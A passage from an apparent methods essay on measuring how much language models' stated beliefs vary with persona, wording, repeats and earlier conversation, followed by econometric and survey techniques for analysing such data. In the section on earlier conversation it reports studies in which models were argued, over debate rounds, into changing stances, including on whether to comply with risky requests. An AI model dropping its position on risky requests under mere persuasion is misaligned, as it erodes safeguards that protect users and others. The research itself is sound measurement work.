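In the invented minimum-wage study, persona accounts for 60% of the variance in log-odds, wording for 7%, the interaction between them for 13% and repeats for 20%. Researchers have measured each of these sources in real language models, as well as the effect of earlier conversation, but usually only one or two at a time. The percentages they report range from under 2% to over 99%, largely because they are percentages of different quantities. The newest systems they tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

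### Persona

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) provide the most useful data on personas in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, because they asked every question ten times. They had 15 language models play 100 personas from PersonaHub and answer the 30 questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard psychological test. Each answer is a rating from 0 to 5, either of how relevant something is to right and wrong or of agreement with a moral statement. They used one wording per question, sent each question separately and set the temperature to 0.1.

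A language model's robustness is 1 divided by the average standard deviation between repeated ratings. Its susceptibility is the standard deviation between the personas' average ratings of a question, averaged over the 30 questions. Robustness varied 33-fold, from 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Susceptibility varied only 1.6-fold, from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two were unrelated, so a model that gives the same rating every time under one persona may still give a very different rating under another. Without a persona, the 15 models gave the questions about purity an average rating of 1.95. One persona raised the average to 4.40, and another lowered it to 1.02.

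These figures allow a rough calculation of how much of the variance in answers to one question comes from persona:

persona share ≈ susceptibility² / (susceptibility² + 1/robustness²)

| Language model | Robustness | Susceptibility | Rough persona share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.75 | over 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.82 | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 1.04 | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.67 | 90% |
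| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.77 | 87% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.70 | 84% |

These shares are all probably higher than in ordinary use, mainly because a temperature of 0.1 removes most of the variation between repeats. Costa and colleagues could use token probabilities to calculate robustness and susceptibility at other temperatures for five OpenAI systems. Robustness fell quickly as the temperature rose, while susceptibility changed much less. If a system had a susceptibility of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5 between repeats at its usual temperature, its persona share would be 0.49/(0.49 + 0.25), or 66%.

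The formula also understates the noise, because squaring the average standard deviation gives less than the average variance. The gap is large when most ratings never change and a few change a lot. Doubling DeepSeek V3's repeat variance to allow for this would lower its persona share from 84% to 72%. Because each question has only one wording, the persona share also includes any interaction between persona and wording, and the total variance leaves out the effect of wording itself.

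Differences between companies accounted for 96% of the variation in robustness (on a log scale). Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mostly from the later stages of training, when companies shape a model's behaviour, and susceptibility from the initial training on text, which is similar across companies. Their inference is plausible, but they compared 15 finished models from six companies and didn't vary how any of them was trained.

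Bernardelle and colleagues used far more personas but a cruder measure. Seven open language models played 200,000 personas and responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which places a respondent on an economic axis and a social axis. Together, the personas covered 14–35% of the compass in models with 7–8 billion parameters and 37–49% in models with 70 billion or more. Coverage reflects how far the most unusual personas reach rather than how much a typical persona varies. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49% of the compass and the 8B version 35%, yet the larger model's personas were on average slightly closer to their common centre (1.45 units, compared with 1.52).

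### The same descriptions in people

Descriptions of this kind usually predict people's answers much less well. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) examined ten sets of human ratings of short texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. They fitted a mixed-effects model with a random effect for each text and fixed effects for the raters' known characteristics, such as age, gender and sometimes political attitudes. These characteristics explained between 0.5% and 11% of the variance in ratings, while the text explained up to about 70%.

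The share of variance explained depends heavily on the question. In American survey data from 2012, similar characteristics explained 72% of the variance in presidential votes. Hu and Collier suggest that political polarisation has made votes easy to predict, whereas judging whether a tweet is hateful depends more on personal interpretation.

People with the same listed characteristics also differ in ways nobody recorded, and this regression counts those differences as unexplained. A language model playing a persona has only the description to work from, so apart from chance, all of its variation between personas must come from the description. We should therefore expect the description to explain a larger share of the variation in the model's answers than the listed characteristics explain in people's answers.

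The details in the description also matter. *Answering the persona, not the person* used personas that listed personal values as well as demographic facts. The values accounted for over half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's. Withholding the three most influential attributes removed about half of the variation that the persona explained. A description such as "a union organiser who distrusts employers" would probably move the minimum-wage answer further than "a union organiser" alone.

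### Wording and answer format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five language models on 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries. Country averages differ less than individuals do, so a shift of this size could still be small compared with the differences between individuals. Khan and colleagues used a temperature of zero, which can exaggerate such shifts.

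In a second experiment, the same systems rated job applicants' cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Changing the rating scale from four to five or six points significantly affected the ratings for five of the six pairs of values. Asking for reasons first significantly affected the ratings for three pairs, as did changing the assigned role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach. Some of these changes could reasonably affect a careful rater. A hiring manager and an applicant might look for different things, and giving reasons first might improve the judgement.

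Khan and colleagues also re-examined a report that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When they made GPT-4o choose between countries on a four-point scale, it ranked some above others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" in every comparison of the 11 countries. A very slight leaning could explain both results, since a forced choice exaggerates it. Training may instead have taught GPT-4o to give the neutral answer whenever one is available. Neither format alone can distinguish these explanations.

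*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) is the largest test of how wording affects answers to moral questions. It separates trivial edits from changes in how a story is told, using 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four language models judged who was at fault, choosing among five verdicts at a temperature of 0.4. Another system then edited each story in several ways, and the four models judged the new versions.

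| Change to the story | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Trivial edits, such as a different place or one irrelevant sentence | 7.5% |
| A brief cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Retelling in neutral first or third person | 24.3% |

They compare these rates with a noise floor that averages 8.3% and conclude that the effect of trivial edits is largely within the noise. But the noise floor is the share of stories for which three runs of the original text did not all agree, while a verdict counts as changed if one new answer differs from the most common of those three. If a language model gives a minority verdict 10% of the time, three runs will disagree for 27% of such stories, but a new answer will differ from the most common verdict only 12% of the time. With two plausible verdicts, chance should change verdicts at between a third and two-thirds of the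 noise-floor rate, or about 3–6% of the time on average. Trivial edits therefore probably do have a small effect. The effect is clearest in GPT-4.1, whose verdicts changed 7.3% of the time with a noise floor of 3.9%.

Verdicts also depended on the instructions. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited stories. Moving the same instructions into the system message, which developers use for general directions, changed 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts and 39% of GPT-4.1's. These rates shouldn't be compared directly with those in the table, because they come from a sample with equal numbers of four verdicts, which has a higher share of ambiguous cases than the full set. Letting the models give free-form advice instead of fixed verdicts changed 55%. Some of that may be classification error, because another language model had to sort the advice into verdicts,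 and two people doing the same job agreed only 66% of the time.

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, tested whether a new wording moves every persona in the same direction. They asked ten language models, under many personas, whether they would be interested in a product that a customer had described. They then split 50 paraphrases of one message about trainers into two halves. Since both halves describe the same product, a test at the usual 5% level should find a difference about 5% of the time. In the worst cases, standard tests that compare the halves persona by persona found a difference in more than 80% of samples.

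The tests failed because, in most of the ten systems, a paraphrase tended to shift the personas' answers in the same direction. This is the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy again, and adding personas makes it worse. Helm and Priebe split the variance due to paraphrasing into a part that all personas share and a part specific to each persona, which correspond to the wording and wording × persona terms in a mixed-effects model. In the invented study, the shared part would be 0.10/(0.10 + 0.20), or a third. To correct the tests, they average over personas first and then test across paraphrases. For nearly every system, 20 paraphrases with 5 repeats each detected a real preference more reliably than 5 paraphrases with 20 repeats each.

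The robustness checks by Bernardelle and colleagues show how much wording and persona each affect answers in the same models. Rewording the prompt moved the average position of all personas by 0.35 units in Qwen2.5-72B, where a typical persona was 1.28 units from the average. In Mistral 7B, both figures were 1.57, so rewording moved the average as far as a typical persona was from it. Larger models were generally more stable when the answer options were reordered, but they were not consistently more stable when the prompt was reworded.

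### A full decomposition for creative tasks

Haase and colleagues estimated all the components at once, but for creativity, not belief. Twelve language models at their default settings each responded 100 times to ten versions of a request for uses of a plastic bottle. The versions included a creative persona, worked examples, small rewordings and spelling errors. An automated system scored the ideas for originality, and the researchers counted them.

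| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Language model × prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeats | 11% | 34% |

A researcher studying one system would leave out the first row. The prompt and its interaction then account for 48.5/59.1, or 82%, of the remaining variance in originality, but only 31% of the variance in the number of ideas. How much prompts seem to matter therefore depends on which feature of the answer the researcher measures.

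The repeat share for originality is low partly because the researchers took the mean score of all the ideas in each response (about 48 ideas on average), which removed much of the chance variation between ideas. Their 95% interval for the prompt share of originality, 35.8–37.1%, is much too narrow for a claim about prompts in general, because they resampled responses but kept the same ten prompts.

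### Earlier conversation

The largest shifts were in a study by Geng and colleagues, in which pairs of language models debated moral dilemmas and whether to comply with risky requests. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its answer in 54.7% of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B in about 25% each. When the other model used a specific persuasion technique, such as presenting relevant facts, GPT-5 changed its answer in 72.7% of cases.

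Reading and research had smaller effects. Six language models read political books and other texts of up to 80,000 words, then answered 51 political questions again. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4 18.4% and GPT-5 13.5%. When the models searched the web themselves, they changed between 1.7% and 10.8% of their answers, possibly because the research software kept only short excerpts and summaries.

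The 54.7% figure is the share of answers that switched from one of two opposed statements to the other, not a 54.7-point fall in GPT-5's confidence. After a debate, GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points away from its initial position on a scale from 0 to 100. The choice of cases probably raised the rate too, because the researchers selected the questions about risky requests from those on which the two systems had initially disagreed.

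Chance contributes to both measures. The percentages include answers that would have changed if the researchers had just asked again. The 100-point measure counts any movement away from the initial side as persuasion, so it includes regression to the mean. Suppose a system's ratings of a claim vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 10. After an initial rating of 60, the next will tend to be nearer 50. Averaged over all initial ratings, the system will seem to have moved about 8 points even if the conversation had no effect. Researchers could estimate how much to subtract by repeating a control group of questions without the conversation.

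Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour by giving the systems tasks in which the choice of action implied a stance. After debates, GPT-5's actions changed in 40.6% of cases, somewhat less often than its stated beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4's actions changed in 40.0%, considerably more often than its stated beliefs. Under persuasion, stated beliefs shifted mostly in the early rounds, but actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

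### Instability or updating on evidence

A model may reasonably change its answer after a conversation that contains evidence. The change counts as instability if the conversation gave no reason for it, or if the answer moved much further than the reasons justified.

Some contexts clearly give a reason to change an answer. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added morally relevant details to dilemmas about breaking a rule, such as that doing so would save more lives or that the people in danger were family. They asked each version in three question forms and both option orders, with ten repeats, so that the effects of wording and chance would largely average out. Most of the 22 language models became 5–15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a small survey of 132 people, the same details produced shifts of 8–12 points. Sensitivity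 of this size is normal in human moral judgement, although people responded most strongly to family ties, while most of the models responded most strongly to consequences.

The results for retold stories are harder to classify. The neutral versions used by van Nuenen and Sachdeva keep the facts the same, which suggests that the verdict should stay the same too. But someone defending their own conduct is a biased witness, so a sensible reader might discount the original forum post. The brief cues are also ambiguous. Adding that friends had criticised the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, and other people's opinions are some evidence, though weak. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised that share by 1.9 points.

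Geng and colleagues tested whether their systems were responding to relevant information by hiding the sentences most closely related to each political question and having the systems read the rest. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading everything and 83–90% after reading the censored versions. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than its specific information. However, Grok 4 also changed 77–90% of its answers after reading only the relevant sentences. Either part alone produced most of the shift, so the test doesn't show which one was responsible when Grok 4 read both.

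Another reason to doubt that these shifts were justified is that the texts included well-known books, such as *The Conservative Mind* and *Development as Freedom*, which the language models had probably encountered in some form during training. Reading a familiar argument again adds little evidence, yet the models' stated beliefs moved towards the politics of whichever texts they had just read.

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) built 526 personas to match people who had taken part in an American experiment. The people answered questions before and after discussing balanced policy briefings, and their hostility towards the opposing party fell by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. After reading the briefings, the personas' hostility rose by 0.50 in GPT-5.1, fell by 1.36 in Gemini 2.0 Flash and barely changed in DeepSeek V3. The comparison is loose because the people had also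 taken part in group discussions and heard from experts.

When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with encyclopaedia articles on topics such as pasta, gardening and chess, hostility fell by 0.75 in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. These articles are not evidence about a political party, so this shift is instability, and it is more than three times the change in the human participants. It also changes how to interpret the effects of the policy briefings, which, compared with irrelevant text, raised hostility by 1.25 in GPT-5.1 and lowered it by only 0.61 in Gemini.

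A belief study can make the same correction by including an unrelated text of similar length. In an invented example, the default assistant gives the minimum-wage claim 73% with no earlier text, 70% after an article on gardening and 60% after an essay on labour markets. The total drop in log-odds is 0.59, of which 0.15 comes from having any earlier text and 0.44 from the essay's content. A real study would need several texts of each kind.

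A regression can't show whether a drop of 0.44 is the right size, because that depends on labour economics. But it can help to have the language model also read an essay of similar quality that argues the opposite. If the model has read both essays and its belief still follows whichever it read last, the order of reading is determining the answer.

### Why the percentages disagree

The percentage of variance attributed to the persona depends on the denominator. The earlier figures from *Answering the persona, not the person*, 62% for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini, are fractions of the variance in real people's answers. As a fraction of the variance in each model's own answers, the persona's contribution is 70% for Gemini and 73% for GPT-5-mini, which reverses their order. GPT-5-mini's answers have only about 64% of the variance of people's answers, so a smaller amount of persona variance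 makes up a larger share of the model's total.

How much answers vary also depends on the range of personas, as in the earlier example with villains. When Bernardelle and colleagues added the label "right-authoritarian" to every persona description, Llama 3.1 70B's average position moved 7.2 units along the social axis, about five times a typical persona's distance from the centre.

Topic can matter almost as much within a single questionnaire. In the study by Costa and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout's susceptibility was 0.67 across all moral questions but 0.32 for those about harm, on which most personas agree. In the study of Reddit stories, verdicts that the other person was at fault changed 9% of the time, compared with 54% for verdicts that nobody was at fault. A set of contested questions will therefore show more variation than a set of easy ones.

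One context can change more of a model's forced-choice answers than another but move its ratings less. This is because a forced-choice answer changes when a belief falls from 51% to 49%, but not when it falls from 95% to 55%. In the persuasion experiments by Geng and colleagues, factual arguments changed 73% of GPT-5's answers and moved its ratings by 29 points, while appeals to values changed 61% of its answers and moved its ratings by 36 points.

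| Study | What varied | Result | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | Persona | 84% to over 99% | Variance in one system's ratings of one question, at a temperature of 0.1 |
| *Answering the persona, not the person* | Persona | 47% and 62% | Variance of real people's answers |
| *Answering the persona, not the person* | Persona | 73% and 70% | Variance of the system's own answers |
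| Bernardelle and colleagues | Persona | 14–49% | Area of the political compass |
| Hu and Collier | Characteristics of human raters | 0.5–11% | Variance of people's ratings across many texts |
| Haase and colleagues | Prompt | 36% and 4% | Variance of responses from 12 systems |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Trivial edits; retelling | 7.5%; 24.3% | Verdicts |
| Geng and colleagues | Debate; reading | 24–55%; 7–27% | Choices between two opposed statements |

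The next table avoids some of these problems by giving the size of each effect that can be converted on a common scale from 0 to 1.

| What changed | Size | Kind of figure | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat, at a temperature of 0.1 | 0.002–0.06 | Standard deviation | Costa and colleagues |
| Persona | 0.13–0.21 | Standard deviation | Costa and colleagues |
| Option order or answer format | Often above 0.11 | Average shift | Khan and colleagues |
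| Irrelevant article | 0.075 | Average shift | Wali and Tayyab |
| Morally relevant detail | Mostly 0.05–0.15 | Average shift in the probability of a choice | Sauter and Schirmer |
| Ten-round debate | 0.13–0.29 | Average movement away from the first rating | Geng and colleagues |

The effects of changing the answer format and the persona look much closer in size on this scale than in percentages. The comparison is still rough because the questions differ and it compares a standard deviation with an average shift.

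## Econometric and survey methods for the same data

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose which wordings and personas to give the language model. Economists more often study groups that people chose for themselves, such as firms or neighbourhoods, and survey researchers have to correct for samples that don't match the population. Both use methods that overlap with mixed-effects models, but often to answer different questions, and they use some of the same terms with different meanings.

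### What economists mean by fixed effects

When economists include "persona fixed effects" in a regression, they estimate a separate intercept for each persona, without assuming that the intercepts follow a bell curve or partially pooling them. They usually do this to remove differences between personas from some other comparison. In a mixed-effects model, a fixed effect is a shift of interest for its own sake, such as the default assistant's. "Separate intercepts" is a clearer name for the economists' version.

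Studies of language models use both meanings. In *QSTN*, Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) generated survey answers under three random seeds, the numbers that start the sampling process, and included fixed effects for the seeds. This is the economists' meaning, because the individual seeds are not of interest in themselves.

Bell, Fairbrother and Jones (2019), in *Fixed and random effects models*, quote an econometrics textbook that calls a group's shift random if it is uncorrelated with the explanatory variables, and fixed if it may be correlated with them. Bell and colleagues object that the real difference is whether the shifts come from a common distribution. They are right that a mixed-effects model can do without assuming zero correlation, but the usual version makes that assumption, and logs of real conversations often violate it.

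### When users choose the persona

Suppose a company has logs of conversations in which users picked a persona and sometimes pasted in an essay on labour markets before asking the minimum-wage question. (These numbers are invented.)

| Persona | Conversations with the essay | Log-odds with it | Conversations without it | Log-odds without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 80 | 1.0 | 20 | 1.5 |
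| Union organiser | 20 | −1.0 | 80 | −0.5 |

The essay lowers the log-odds by 0.5 for both personas. But the average log-odds is 0.6 across all conversations with the essay and −0.1 across those without it, so the essay seems to raise the belief by 0.7. This estimate has the wrong sign because people who chose the economist, which gives higher answers anyway, pasted the essay more often.

The within-group estimator avoids this error by comparing each persona only with itself:

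answer − persona's average answer = effect × (essay − persona's average for essay) + noise

The variable "essay" is 1 if a conversation includes the essay and 0 if it doesn't. The economist's average answer is 1.1 and its average for "essay" is 0.8. A conversation with the essay is 0.1 below the economist's average answer and 0.2 above its average for "essay", so the effect is −0.1/0.2 = −0.5. The union organiser's conversations give the same result. Giving each persona a separate intercept produces exactly this estimate.

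An ordinary random-effects model subtracts only part of each persona's average. When every persona has *n* conversations, the fraction is

1 − √(noise variance / (noise variance + n × persona variance))

With a persona variance of 0.90 and a noise variance of 0.50, this is 53% for two conversations per persona and 93% for a hundred. The rest of the difference between personas gets mixed into the essay's estimated effect. The problem is therefore worst in logs with many personas and only a few conversations for each.

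Random effects are safe in the invented crossed study because the researcher put the essay before exactly half of every persona's questions. The average for "essay" is 0.5 for all 30 personas, so it can't be correlated with their shifts, and both methods give the same effect. Arkhangelsky and Imbens (2018), in *The Role of the Propensity Score in Fixed Effect Models*, point out that when assignment is random, the separate-intercepts estimate also converges on the right average effect even if the regression has the wrong form.

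### Mundlak's device and the Hausman test

Separate intercepts have a cost. They absorb everything that stays constant within a persona, so the researcher can't estimate the effect of, say, a persona's political label. They also say nothing about personas outside the data. In 1978 the economist Yair Mundlak found a way to keep the random effects and still get the within-group estimate, by adding each group's average as another variable:

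answer = μ + within effect × essay + contextual effect × persona's share of conversations with the essay + persona shift + noise

With many personas like the two in the table, the within effect would be −0.5 and the contextual effect about 3.3. The contextual effect is large because of which personas attract users who paste essays, not because of what the essays do. In lme4, the formula is `logodds ~ essay + essay_share + (1 | persona)`. Bell and colleagues recommend starting with a version of this regression in all analyses of grouped data.

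Logs usually have more than one grouping, such as persona and month. Wooldridge (2021), in *Two-Way Fixed Effects, the Two-Way Mundlak Regression, and Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, showed that adding the averages for both groupings to an ordinary regression gives the same estimate as fitting a separate intercept for every group in both. *The Two-way Mundlak Estimator* extends the result to random effects.

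Economists often use the Hausman test to choose between separate intercepts and random effects. For a single effect, the test statistic is

(within-group estimate − random-effects estimate)² / (variance of the within-group estimate − variance of the random-effects estimate)

If the estimates are −0.50 and −0.20, with standard errors of 0.10 and 0.08, the statistic is 0.09/0.0036 = 25. This exceeds 3.84, the critical value at the 5% level, so the researcher would reject the ordinary random-effects model. Bell and colleagues argue that the test checks whether the effect within groups equals the effect between them, and Mundlak's regression already estimates both. In the simulations in *Random-Effects, Fixed-Effects and the within-between Specification for Clustered Data* (Dieleman and Templin, 2014), the test picked the estimator with the smallest error only 61% of the time. Mundlak's regression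 is just as easy to run, so there is little reason to rely on the test.

None of these methods helps if the problem arises within a persona. A user who dislikes an answer may paste in an essay to change it, so the essay would tend to appear in conversations where the belief was already unusual. Researchers who study language models have a remedy that economists lack, which is to copy each logged conversation, insert or remove the essay, and ask the question again.

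### Cluster-robust standard errors

A cluster is a group of answers that may resemble each other, such as all the answers from one persona. Cluster-robust standard errors leave the ordinary average or regression as it is and correct only its margin of error. For an average of *n* answers, the calculation is

clustered error² = ordinary error² + (sum of products for pairs in the same cluster) / n²

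Each product is one answer's deviation from the overall average times another's. The sum includes every pair in both orders, so if two of the union organiser's answers are 1.2 and 0.8 below average, they add 2 × 1.2 × 0.8 = 1.92 to it. If answers within clusters are unrelated, positive and negative products cancel and the correction disappears.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences to AI evaluation. He treated test questions as draws from a much larger population and grouped related questions into clusters. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering roughly tripled the standard error of an Anthropic model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The standard error rose 1.9-fold on a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages, but only 1.1-fold on another reading test.

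Miller's formula handles one kind of cluster at a time, which isn't enough for a crossed belief study. In the invented study of 20 wordings and 30 personas, clustering by persona gives a standard error of 0.174 for the average log-odds, and clustering by wording gives 0.074. The second figure matches the earlier one for a fixed set of personas because clustering only by wording treats the 30 personas as the only ones of interest.

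Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, proposed a correction for crossed groups. The researcher adds the squared standard errors from clustering by persona and by wording, then subtracts the squared standard error from clustering by combination of the two. Without the subtraction, pairs of answers from the same combination would be counted twice. In the example, this gives 0.0304 + 0.0054 − 0.0021 = 0.0337, or a standard error of 0.184. Some variants skip the subtraction, which gives 0.189. Both are close to the 0.188 from the mixed-effects model.

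The method needs many clusters, however many answers each contains. Lin advises against conventional cluster-robust errors when clusters are few and recommends bias-corrected versions or sensitivity analyses. A simple adjustment is to replace 1.96 with the value from a t distribution whose degrees of freedom are one less than the smaller number of clusters. With 20 wordings this value is 2.09, which widens the interval for the average belief from 61–76% to 60–77%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars for AI tests are inadequate when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. A belief study with 3,000 answers but only 20 wordings has much the same problem.

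Miller also recommended paired comparisons when two systems answer the same questions. Suppose two language models each have a standard error of 0.188 for their average belief, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 because the same personas and wordings tend to raise both models' answers. Treating the averages as independent gives a standard error of 0.27 for the difference between them. Subtracting one model's answers from the other's before averaging reduces it to 0.12.

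Software has since made these methods easier to use. *evalci* (2026) introduces a Python library with clustered errors, paired comparisons and other routines, all of them "decades old". It attributes Miller's threefold increase to sampling the same item repeatedly, but the increase came from different questions about the same passage. However, only 16% of 445 papers on AI benchmarks ran any statistical test, according to a count cited in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*.

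Clustering suits belief data in one respect: it doesn't require persona shifts to follow a bell curve, so it can handle personas that split into two opposed groups. But it doesn't estimate how much beliefs vary across personas, and it can't improve the estimate for a single persona with few answers. It also doesn't change the average itself. If one persona has 1,000 conversations in a log and another has 50, the plain average gives the first 20 times the weight. With the variances above, a mixed-effects model gives them almost equal weight, because both personas' averages are precise.

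### Random coefficients and mixed logit

Economists call random slopes random coefficients. Bell and colleagues give two examples of the risk of omitting them. A well-known study found that countries with more public debt grew more slowly. Allowing the effect to differ between countries left the estimate unchanged but tripled its standard error, from 0.003 to 0.009. In another study, democracy seemed to lower tariffs, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once it could vary between countries, and the original result depended on a single country, Bangladesh. In a belief study, a single unusual persona could similarly make an effect appear to hold across personas.

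The mixed logit applies random coefficients to choices between several options. Suppose a language model has to recommend one of several policies for low-paid workers. An ordinary logit gives each option a score based on its features and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax formula. A mixed logit lets the weight on each feature differ between personas, and then averages:

P(option k) = average over personas of [e^(score of k for that persona) / sum of e^(score) over all options]

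The averaging matters when options resemble each other. Suppose half the personas strongly favour a higher minimum wage and half strongly favour a tax credit, so each policy gets 50% of the choices. If the researcher adds a second, nearly identical tax credit, it would take its support from the first, leaving the minimum wage with 50% and each credit with 25%. A mixed logit can reproduce this, but an ordinary logit keeps the ratio between the original options fixed and predicts 33% for each of the three. With only two options, a mixed logit is the same as the mixed-effects model with random slopes for yes/no answers.

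### Why noise makes logit coefficients hard to compare

A logit imagines that the system chooses the option with the highest utility, where utility is a score plus random noise. Nobody observes the units of utility, so the software fixes the size of the noise and measures everything else relative to it. The coefficient it reports is really

effect on utility / scale of the noise

For example, if a language model answers with a single token, lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles every log-odds. This doubles every coefficient and quadruples the variance between personas, although the underlying scores stay the same. If a persona's effect is 0.8 in one language model and 1.6 in another, the persona may have moved the second language model more, or the second may just answer less randomly.

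Ratios of coefficients avoid the problem because the noise scale cancels. Suppose one system's coefficients are 0.6 for each extra pound in the hourly wage and −0.3 for each thousand jobs lost, and another's are 1.2 and −0.6. For both, an extra pound offsets the loss of 2,000 jobs. Predicted probabilities are also comparable if the researcher wants to compare behaviour, including its noise. Stated probabilities are better still, because the statistical model for them estimates noise across repeats as a separate variance.

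### Utility Engineering

The best-known use of a random-utility model on AI systems is by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which the model preferred. For most experiments they asked each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. They assumed that each outcome's utility varies around an average *m* with a standard deviation *s*, which gives

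P(x preferred to y) = Φ((m_x − m_y) / √(s_x² + s_y²))

Φ converts its input to a probability using the normal curve. If the averages differ by 1, the system chooses x 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, and 76% of the time when both are 1.

Larger models' choices fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. The largest models also named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when answering open questions. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as language models grow, and the low rate of cycles is good evidence of consistent rankings. Mazeika and colleagues also report that larger models choose more decisively, but that could mean stronger preferences or less noise, and choices alone can't separate the two.

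The study's most striking result was that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

and found the numbers of lives with equal utility. The units of utility cancel, so noise scale isn't the difficulty here. But if two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate is *e* to the power of (difference in b)/a, which can turn a slight leaning into a large ratio. With an *a* of 0.2, a utility gap of only 0.46 becomes a tenfold difference. A slight leaning would also fit GPT-4o's "no preference" answers in the test by Khan and colleagues.

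Mazeika and colleagues handled wording by averaging and by spot checks. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, because some models kept choosing "A" whichever outcome it stood for. They interpret this as a way of expressing indifference. GPT-4o, for example, chose "A" in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000, but it always chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Averaging over orders also improved predictions of held-out choices. However, a small constant bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern by outweighing weak preferences. A fixed effect for option order would estimate that bias instead of averaging it away.

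The study tested other changes of wording only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, small changes of syntax, rephrased questions, different option labels and long stretches of unrelated software text. This suggests that the overall ranking is stable. But the correlation across many outcomes can be high even when a few utilities change a lot, and the study doesn't estimate a variance component for wording.

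Personas changed the utilities much more. When Llama 3.3 70B played American politicians, the correlation between their utilities ranged from 0.98 for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. The main results therefore describe the default assistant's utilities, and a one-line instruction can replace them with very different ones. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) later applied the method to 144 scenarios about education, with ten repeats of all 10,296 possible pairs. We would have learned more about how stable such preferences are from the same number of queries with fewer repeats and several personas or wordings.

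### Weighting answers to match real use

Multilevel regression with poststratification estimates what a population thinks from an unrepresentative sample. Pollsters fit a mixed-effects model to the answers, use it to predict the average answer for every combination of traits such as age, region and education, and weight each prediction by that group's share of the population. Partial pooling gives sensible predictions even for groups with few or no respondents.

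For a language model, the groups could be combinations of persona type, topic and conversation length. The simplest case has two groups, the default assistant and assigned personas. Suppose the default assistant gives the minimum-wage claim an average probability of 0.77 and the personas give it 0.66. If 90% of real conversations use the default assistant, the average weighted by use is 0.9 × 0.77 + 0.1 × 0.66 = 0.76. Weighting the two groups equally would give 0.72. A plain average over the default assistant and 30 personas, with the same number of answers from each, would give 0.66, because the assistant would be only one of 31 characters.

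The researcher has to average probabilities here, not log-odds, to get the probability a typical user would see. The shares of use can be fairly rough, because the result stays between 0.75 and 0.76 if the default assistant's share is anywhere between 80% and 95%. But weighting can't correct for differences within a group. If the sampled personas are mostly professionals and real users mostly choose fictional characters, the figure of 0.66 is wrong before any weighting.

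### Specification curves

Some choices in a study have several defensible options. A researcher could collect stated probabilities or token probabilities, replace 100% with 99.5% or 99.9%, drop refusals or fill them in, and draw personas from either of two libraries. These four choices give 16 versions of the study. Specification-curve analysis runs all of them, plots the estimates from lowest to highest, and marks below each one which choices produced it. If the eight estimates from token probabilities all lie below the eight from stated probabilities, the plot shows that the type of probability matters most.

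When a language model serves as a measuring instrument, the choice of model can matter as much as any of these. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven language models score 1,946 transcripts of company earnings calls on 13 measures, and ran the same regressions of stock returns on each model's scores. For sentiment and uncertainty, the direction and statistical significance of the effects stayed the same, but their sizes varied by up to 60%. For other measures, switching models could reverse the direction of the effect or make it significant, and a researcher using only one model would not have detected these differences.

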